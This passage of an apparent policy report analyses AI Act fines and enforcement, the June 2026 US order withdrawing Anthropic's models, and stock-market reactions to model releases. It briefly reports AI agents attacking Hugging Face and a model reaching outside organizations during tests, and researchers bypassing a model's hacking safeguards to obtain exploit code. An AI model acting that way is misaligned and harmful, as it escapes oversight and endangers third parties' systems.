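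The Commission can fine a company that ignores these measures, although the law calls them requests. *Article 101* in the European Commission's text also permits fines for breaking the Act's other rules, failing to answer a request for information and refusing access to a model. In each case the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. Before it decides, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

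Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company with many European customers, this could be worse than a fine. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose about $1.5 billion in eight weeks without European sales, as much as the maximum fine, and some customers would switch to a rival in the meantime. But the European businesses that rely on the model would suffer too, which makes the threat less credible except in an emergency.

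### What a 3 percent fine is worth

For the same company, the maximum fine is 3 percent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. The table shows the expected fine at three rates of detection. The last column gives the length of a delay that would cost the company as much as the expected fine, assuming the delayed model would have added 2 percent to its revenue (about $19 million a week).

| Chance of detection and a maximum fine | Expected fine | Delay that costs the same |
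|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15 million | 5 days |
| 10% | $150 million | 8 weeks |
| 50% | $750 million | 39 weeks |

Under the compliance inequality, a company with no rival and nothing to lose except the fine would break a rule that delayed its model by a week if it thought the chance of being fined was 1 percent, but would accept the delay if it thought the chance was 10 percent. If the model would have added 10 percent to revenue, every delay in the table would be a fifth as long.

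Doubling the fine and doubling the chance of detection have the same effect on the expected fine, but detection matters more here because there is much more room to raise it. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, raising it to 10 percent adds $135 million to the expected fine, while doubling the maximum fine adds $15 million. To match the effect of 10 percent detection by raising the fine alone, legislators would need a maximum of 30 percent of annual turnover. Matching 50 percent detection would take 150 percent. The Commission can also hire more inspectors without amending the Act.

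Under SB 53, the fine would be far below the cost of a week's delay even if detection were certain. The AI Act's fines are large enough for the chance of detection to matter, unless the gain from a violation exceeds the maximum fine. If skipping a safeguard gains the company $300 million, a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine cancels the gain. If it secures a lead worth $2 billion, even certain detection would not be enough, and only a withdrawal or other losses could deter the company.

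A large fine is less likely than the detection of a problem, because the Commission must also prove intent or negligence and its decision must hold up in court. If detection, proof and court review each had a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance would be 12.5 percent. The Commission must also set the fine in proportion to the gravity and duration of the violation, so it would probably reserve the maximum for the worst cases. A typical fine of $300 million would reduce every expected fine in the table by four fifths.

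The cap on fines depends on turnover, so it differs between companies. Google earns most of its money from advertising. If the Commission counts the turnover of the whole group, Google risks a much larger fine than a company that sells only AI, even if both make the same amount from their models.

### Who would notice a violation

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. That is roughly one person for each of the 30 or more companies that the Commission questioned about copyright in August. If the unit concentrated on five frontier companies, it would have about seven people for each company to follow its several generations of models and many internal experiments.

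Some violations take hardly any staff to detect, since anyone can see that a company has not published its training summary. It is much harder for regulators in Brussels to establish whether engineers ran a required test properly or ignored a worrying result. The chance of detection is therefore likely to be high for the duties that are easy to meet and low for the ones that could delay a model.

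The European Commission says that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and that it has invited bids for technical assistance, including testing the safety and security of AI agents. The AI Office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models. However, employees may hesitate to report a company in which they own shares.

Hiring more inspectors would cost little compared with the sums at stake. If 36 more people cost €5 million a year and raised the chance of detection from 1 to 2 percent, the expected fine would rise by $15 million for every company of the size in the example. Recruiting inspectors may be harder than funding them, since frontier companies want the same people and can pay them far more.

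### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions.

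Accounts differ on how many companies the European Commission asked about their practices. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives a total of more than 30. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright and had also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security. She did not name those developers or say how many there were.

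The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal inquiries, omissions that were easy to spot. The security questions concerned how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

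In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these to the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. According to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of August, so there may not have been a second round of requests.

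The Commission had not opened a formal proceeding by December 6. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

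Even an investigation that opened in December would start five months after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A fine might still deter the next violation, but it would come too late to affect the models that were competing when the accident happened.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both accidents happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) report that lawyers question how far the Act reaches. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the accidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidance partly supports this view, because it includes risks that stem from a model's development.

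The exemption is easier to defend for an experimental model than for one already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the attack was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was on the European market at the time, OpenAI would have had to control its systemic risks anyway, and it would matter less that the accident happened during a test. If the Commission loses this argument, the Act will have little force over frontier companies' most dangerous experiments.

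### Signing the code of practice, or refusing to

Most companies have responded to the Act by signing its code of practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that do not sign have the same legal duties, but must convince the Commission in some other way that they meet them.

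The Commission gave companies incentives to sign the code. During the first year, it treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended in August 2026, but the Commission must still take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If this reduced the expected fine by a fifth, the company in the example would save an expected $30 million at a 10 percent chance of detection.

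Signing the code also gives rivals some assurance, because all signatories accept the same commitments. A careful company therefore takes on less extra legal risk by signing than by writing a strict framework under SB 53. But the code is only partly a common rule, because each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The code is probably why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has numbered tiers.

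Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act itself. Refusing to sign is legal, and a company might reasonably prefer to argue about the Act alone rather than add a long list of commitments that lawyers could quote against it, though critics could suspect Meta of wanting to do less than its rivals. The Commission has warned that it may send more requests for information to companies that do not sign.

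xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. A company that wanted to save as much time as possible in the race would more likely have refused the safety chapter, which calls for work before release. Copyright may simply have looked more expensive, because an admission about training data could help the authors and publishers who sue AI companies.

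### Releasing products later in Europe

A company can also comply by keeping a model out of the EU until it can meet the rules. In the example, a new model adds $1 billion a year to revenue, a fifth of it in the EU. A four-week delay costs $77 million if it applies everywhere and $15 million if it applies only in the EU. A company that releases on time elsewhere also keeps up with its rivals in the larger part of the market.

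Several companies have delayed products in Europe, though mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months later than in the United States, after answering questions from the Irish data protection authority. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its image-processing models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main dispute there was over the use of personal data for training. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU about eleven weeks later.

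None of these cases is good evidence about the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. Companies also delay products for ordinary reasons, such as translation or a shortage of computing power, and blaming regulation can help their lobbying. The cases do show that companies can bear the commercial effects of a short delay in Europe.

Withholding a model from the EU may reduce fraud and bad advice from a chatbot there, but it does little to protect Europeans from an agent that escapes during a test in California. The agent can attack a computer in Paris as easily as one in New York.

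Withholding a model from release does not always exempt a company from the Act. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that kept its best model for itself but used it to run a chatbot for Europeans might still have to comply, though it probably would not if it used the model only for research.

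### Lobbying and the postponed rules

Companies have tried to change the Act since before it was law. While legislators were drafting it, OpenAI argued that they should not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years.

They got some of what they wanted. The high-risk rules cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and most of them were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Amendments that the Commission calls the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

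The Commission said it proposed the change because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and some countries had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. These were real problems, and it would have been unfair to fine companies for failing to meet a standard that did not exist. Both the practical problems and the lobbying favored the change, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved by itself.

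Companies may still have learned from the postponement that deadlines can move. The Commission's amended text of the law is dated July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had spent money to be ready on time was no better off under these rules than a rival that had gambled on a delay. If companies think the next deadline has an even chance of being postponed, the expected penalty for being unprepared is half as large.

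The amendments did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which began on schedule. They also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. But companies have seen that the EU will move a date when enough of them aren't ready, so a company that is slow to comply has more protection if others are slow too.

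### Whether strict rules cost Europe investment

Critics usually argue that the Act drives money and talent out of the EU. As in California, they say compliance costs hurt small companies most. An American start-up can grow at home and deal with the Act later, while a European one faces it from its first customer. Investors who expect this will prefer the American company.

Evidence from the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, gives some support to this. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture capital deals for EU technology companies then fell relative to those in the United States, with newer companies among the most affected. Their results cover the short run, and a privacy law that applies to almost every business is not closely comparable to rules aimed at a few dozen model developers.

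Europe was also far behind the United States in AI investment long before August 2025. Its capital markets are smaller, its energy is more expensive, and its companies must work across many languages and national laws. The Act may have widened the gap somewhat, but it cannot be the main cause.

The concern about investment is least plausible for the rules on general-purpose models. As Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these rules apply to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that moves from Paris to San Francisco escapes them only if it also gives up its European customers. The heaviest duties fall on models that cost a great deal to train, which most start-ups do not build. The concern is more plausible for the postponed high-risk rules, which apply to many more small companies.

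### Whether a large market can set rules for everyone

Supporters of the Act answer that Europe's size lets it set rules for the whole world. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as "the world's top AI regulator" when enforcement began. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect. It arises when a large market has strict rules and a regulator able to enforce them, its customers cannot easily move away, and companies find it cheaper to meet one standard everywhere than to make several versions.

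If this happens, the Act works somewhat like a common rule for competing companies. Every company that wants European customers has to do the same safety work, so none loses ground to the others by doing it. In the example, a company that refuses gives up perhaps a fifth of its revenue, which rivals that stay in Europe can spend on research.

European rules should spread most when they cover work that a company cannot divide by country. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, and securing a model against theft protects it for customers everywhere. Companies can also easily reuse tests. OpenAI's decision to cover California and the EU in one framework is a small example. Companies can easily vary release dates and product features by country, so European rules on those are less likely to spread.

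The regulator's capability is the more doubtful condition. Companies will not reorganize their work around a rule they don't expect to be enforced, and so far the AI Office, which has 36 evaluators, has sent them requests for information. According to Lawfare's analysis, the office's choices in its first months of enforcement will likely shape whether companies take the code of practice seriously.

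The Act also sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. In Gan's model, a rule that does not limit speed does not stop the race, even if every company obeys it. The Commission's influence depends on sales in Europe. A company that keeps its most capable model for internal research needs no European customers for it, so the threat of losing the European market gives the company little reason to slow down.

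## The US order that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 19 days. The government did not fine Anthropic, and there was no published rule for the company to have broken. The European Commission can also make a company withdraw a model, but it had not done so by early December 2026.

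In a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the system that grew out of this episode "de facto" licensing. In practice, companies need the government's permission to release their most capable models, although no law requires it.

### From a voluntary review to a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. He gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Companies would let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities.

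The order bars reading these provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. But the order left intact every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected cybersecurity partners could use it. Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview in April. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*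 (2026).

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

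### Using export controls to recall a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has often used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to impose a restriction this broad.

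The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first is a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This regulation fits the order poorly, because the order applied to Canadians as much as to Russians.

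It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. The department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought the department lacked this power.

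Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But the export rules let a company give a foreign national in the United States a compiled program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal position at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

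An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Courts rarely decide a new legal question that quickly, so the weak legal basis did little to reduce the sanction's effect.

### Whether Fable was dangerous

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

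Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) does not mention such a request. It says that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

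Anthropic ran these tests itself and had billions of dollars at stake in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this capability from foreign intelligence services, which could use Kimi instead. The government has not published evidence for its position, though it may have good reasons for secrecy.

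### The terms of the return

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of US organizations use Mythos again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so compliance inconveniences customers too. Anthropic says government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a recall.

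Anthropic also made promises about its future conduct:

- to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to report significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse quickly;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

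Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. But the executive order had asked companies to give early access voluntarily, and according to DW, Lutnick listed cooperation on "future models" among the reasons for lifting the controls. He also reserved the right to impose them again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

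### The cost of 19 days off the market

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Because the company was growing fast, this estimate assumes that it took in a third less in June, about $123 million a day, or $2.3 billion over 19 days. Anthropic kept most of that revenue because its other models stayed on sale and Fable had been out for only three days.

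Anthropic's loss from the withdrawal depends on how much the two models would have added to its revenue. If they would have added 2 percent, as in the SB 53 example, the loss was $47 million. At 10 percent, it was $234 million. Even at 0.05 percent, the loss would have been more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

These figures may be too high, because Anthropic could use the idle computing power for other customers, or too low, because they leave out customers who moved to a rival for good. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing and was worth more than $900 billion, so if the order lowered its value by even 0.1%, its shareholders lost at least $900 million. Revenue in the next quarter suggests that most customers stayed or came back.

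A withdrawal also differs from a fine because it takes away the lead a company gained by moving fast. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, each company gained 90 by violating the rule, even after the expected penalty. Suppose the regulator can also withdraw a violator's model soon enough to cancel its lead of 100. Both companies then do better by complying if the chance of withdrawal is above 90 percent. If the withdrawal lasts long enough to hand the lead to the rival, the violator loses 200 instead of 100, and a chance above 45 percent is enough. The sanction grows with the value of the lead, so legislators do not have to keep raising it.

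### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to limit the model at first to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26. The general release followed on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the day after news that the administration had approved it.

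Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The order of events supports this. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a government request and had its models taken off the market, and OpenAI then accepted the government's next request. OpenAI's explanation is also compatible with deterrence. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected to do worse by refusing.

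OpenAI gave up 13 days of general sales by waiting. If refusing risked a 19-day withdrawal, and sales were the same each day, waiting would have reduced expected lost sales only if the chance of a withdrawal was above 68 percent. But OpenAI could not know how long a withdrawal would last, and for a 90-day withdrawal the threshold was about 14 percent. A withdrawal is also more harmful than a delay because it disrupts customers who have begun to rely on the model.

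There are other explanations. OpenAI may have shared some of the concern about hacking. It described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government and said it had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards. It also wanted a say in the new framework. Fortune noted that OpenAI called its case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

The delay also put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage than it would have in a normal month, because its main rival's best public model was off the market until July 1. Anthropic faced a harder choice, since it would have had to take a model away from people who were already using it. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have agreed to wait if it had not seen what happened to Anthropic, because there was no earlier request to compare.

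### Unclear criteria and unpublished terms

A sanction deters a company only if obeying makes the sanction less likely. Suppose a withdrawal costs $234 million, and a company thinks it has a 30 percent chance of one if it refuses the government's requests. Cooperation would be worth $70 million if the company thought it would eliminate that risk, but only $23 million if the company thought it would lower the risk to 20 percent. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, and it still had to withdraw the model three days after launch.

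On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he had used, what would persuade him to lift the controls, and whether he had tested other companies' models the same way. They also asked whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The new framework has not made the criteria clearer to the public. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's Lawfare analysis found that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information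 about the framework. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret.

Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to cooperate in an assurance game, because a company can't trust its rivals to comply if it doesn't know what they have promised. Some of the secrecy is avoidable. Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that companies would at least know whether the government was reviewing them.

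### Whether the order singled out Anthropic

Anthropic and the administration were already feuding. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had responded by designating it a supply chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the earlier decision to stop working with Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly did not plan to put similar controls on comparable models.

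The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that the order against Anthropic was not only revenge. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a misguided response. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, with a threat of prosecution.

A sanction against one company helps its rivals, whatever the motive. A business customer who lost Fable on a Friday evening could sign up for GPT-5.5 on Saturday. Companies therefore have a reason to report flaws in each other's models, which could help uncover more weaknesses but would also encourage exaggeration. Amazon had less reason than most to exaggerate because it owns part of Anthropic.

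Conner worries more about future abuse. A president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access as a "trusted partner," and do either in secret. A company facing this risk may decide that pleasing the administration protects it better than careful testing does. Anthropic proposes that Congress write rules that, unlike the June order, apply equally to every frontier company.

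### The case for speed and discretion

The US government took Fable off the market three days after its release. California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the European Commission had not opened a formal proceeding after nearly five months. If a model can help attackers break into power grids or banks, they may need only a few days to do it. Publishing the evidence that a model can do this could teach attackers the technique, and a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them without making it safer.

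Risking a mistaken withdrawal can also be worthwhile. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion in damage and a 19-day withdrawal costs Anthropic $47 million to $234 million. To cover its cost, the withdrawal must lower the chance of an attack by at least 0.5 percentage points at the low estimate, or 2.3 at the high one. This leaves out losses to everyone else, including the security teams that were using the models to find flaws in their own systems. The withdrawal also removes very little danger if other models can do the same thing.

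Officials may have had no better tool than a private, one-off order. Just Security's analysis of the directive suggests that the Commerce Department may be able to act only through such orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI. But these orders carry their own risks, and Rozenshtein points out that banning foreign employees from a model could lock out some of the researchers needed to repair it.

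The order's critics accept that the government may sometimes need to act quickly. Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, and Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. An emergency can explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no public warning on June 12, but not why the framework for later releases was still secret in October.

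## Market rewards for new capabilities and spending on safety

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models three days after their release. Investors can react faster, raising or lowering a company's value by billions of dollars on the day a new model appears. If they reward capability and ignore safety, managers have a reason to favor capability whenever the two compete for staff, chips or time, including the time needed to comply with rules.

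Market pressure can weaken compliance only if investors reward news about new capabilities and that reward changes what companies spend on safety. There is a fair amount of evidence on how markets react to such news, but much less on how companies respond.

### How to measure a market's reaction

Economists use event studies to measure how investors react to news. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, predict its return on the day of the news, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

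Suppose a company's shares rise 4 percent on the day it releases a model, while the market rises 1 percent. The company's beta, which measures how strongly its shares respond to the market, is 1.2, so they would probably have risen 1.2 percent anyway. The abnormal return is

4% − 1.2 × 1% = 2.8%.

If the company was worth $2 trillion, investors valued the news at $56 billion, provided that nothing else affected the company that day.

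Shares also move for no obvious reason. If this company's shares typically stray from the prediction by 1.5 percent a day, they stray by 2.8 percent or more on about one day in 16, so a single release is weak evidence. Averaging over 30 separate releases would reduce the typical error to about 0.3 percent. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because some investors hear about a model early and others take time to understand it, but a longer period includes more unrelated news.

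Close competition makes an industry index less reliable for predicting a company's stock return. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. An index that includes AMD then rises too, so an analyst who uses it to predict Intel's return will predict too high a return and overstate Intel's loss. A study that compares Alphabet, Google's parent company, with an index full of its AI rivals could make the same error.

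Anthropic's first two days on the stock market show why a stock's return needs to be adjusted for the market's movement. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and closed up 17 percent at $97.17, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026). The next day they fell more than 11 percent, but the Nasdaq index also fell more than 3 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). Anthropic's abnormal return that day would be about −7 percent with a beta of 1.2 and −5 percent with a beta of 2, but nobody can estimate a beta from one day of trading. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) noted that even the strong debut had failed to revive investors' enthusiasm for the sector.

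### What happens to share prices when a model comes out

The largest recent study is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026). They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, to find which companies' shares tend to rise when AI use grows quickly. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

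Shares in the most exposed companies did better by 1.7 percentage points from the day of a release to five trading days later. The difference fell to 0.9 points and was only weakly significant after Borri and colleagues adjusted for other known influences on share prices. Investors reacted less to 36 releases by other developers.

In AlphaGalileo's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens*, Liu concludes that equity markets now reward companies for being close to the frontier models. This fairly describes companies that gain from AI use, but the study did not measure rewards for the companies that build the models. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, was the most exposed company in the S&P 500, while the chip designer AMD was among those with the most negative exposure.

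Other studies have the same limitation. *OpenAI's technological announcements*, by Chou, Chen and He, found that Taiwanese companies associated with AI did better than similar companies after OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened over longer windows. Those companies may sell more hardware when OpenAI does well, but the data do not cover OpenAI's own investors.

News of new AI capabilities can also lower other companies' share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines three pieces of news about Anthropic between January and March 2026. Around the second, on February 24, share prices fell most among service vendors whose revenue AI threatened most directly, and trading in their shares was roughly double its usual volume. The analysis is exploratory, and one event cannot establish a pattern.

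Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether developers profit. It covers 392 benchmark records that models set between February 2023 and March 2026. The average abnormal return was +2.4 percent for Google's records and −1.3 percent for OpenAI's. OpenAI has no listed shares, so the second figure must be for another company's shares, presumably those of Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

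These figures deserve little weight. The four Microsoft records all have exactly the same return, which suggests that the study counted one release four times. A new model often sets several records at once, so the study probably covers far fewer than 392 separate events, and its results look more certain than they are. The study also concludes that investors do not care about benchmark records, which is hard to reconcile with the significant returns it reports.

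Investors therefore seem to revalue companies when a frontier model comes out. There is much less evidence that they reward the developer itself, partly because few developers have been publicly traded long enough to study.

### What it costs to fall behind

The clearest market reactions on record are losses. In February 2023, Google published a video in which its new chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell about 7.7 percent the day reporters pointed out the error, reducing its market value by roughly $100 billion, while the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent. The AI Incident Database's *Google shareholders* lists the shareholders as victims of the error.

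The day before Google's error about the telescope, Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and investors were already asking whether Google had fallen behind. They probably took the error as evidence that it had, since the error by itself cannot have cost Alphabet $100 billion.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caused a larger fall in January 2025 with its model R1. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares it with the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, in July 2026:

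| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well on mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $15 for an early version of o1. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips, and Nvidia, which makes most of them, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Demand for AI chips did not decline in the following 18 months, so the investors seem to have been wrong.

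Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier, but Moonshot priced it closer to its American rivals' models. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, lost the most. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring model with downloadable weights until Kimi K3 came out. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models, lost only about 1 percent. Taboga suggests that they can rely on other businesses and loyal customers, unlike a company that sells little besides its models.

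These are raw price changes, and both periods included other important news. In July 2026, companies were reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Even so, Zhipu's new competitor probably contributed to its 35 percent loss.

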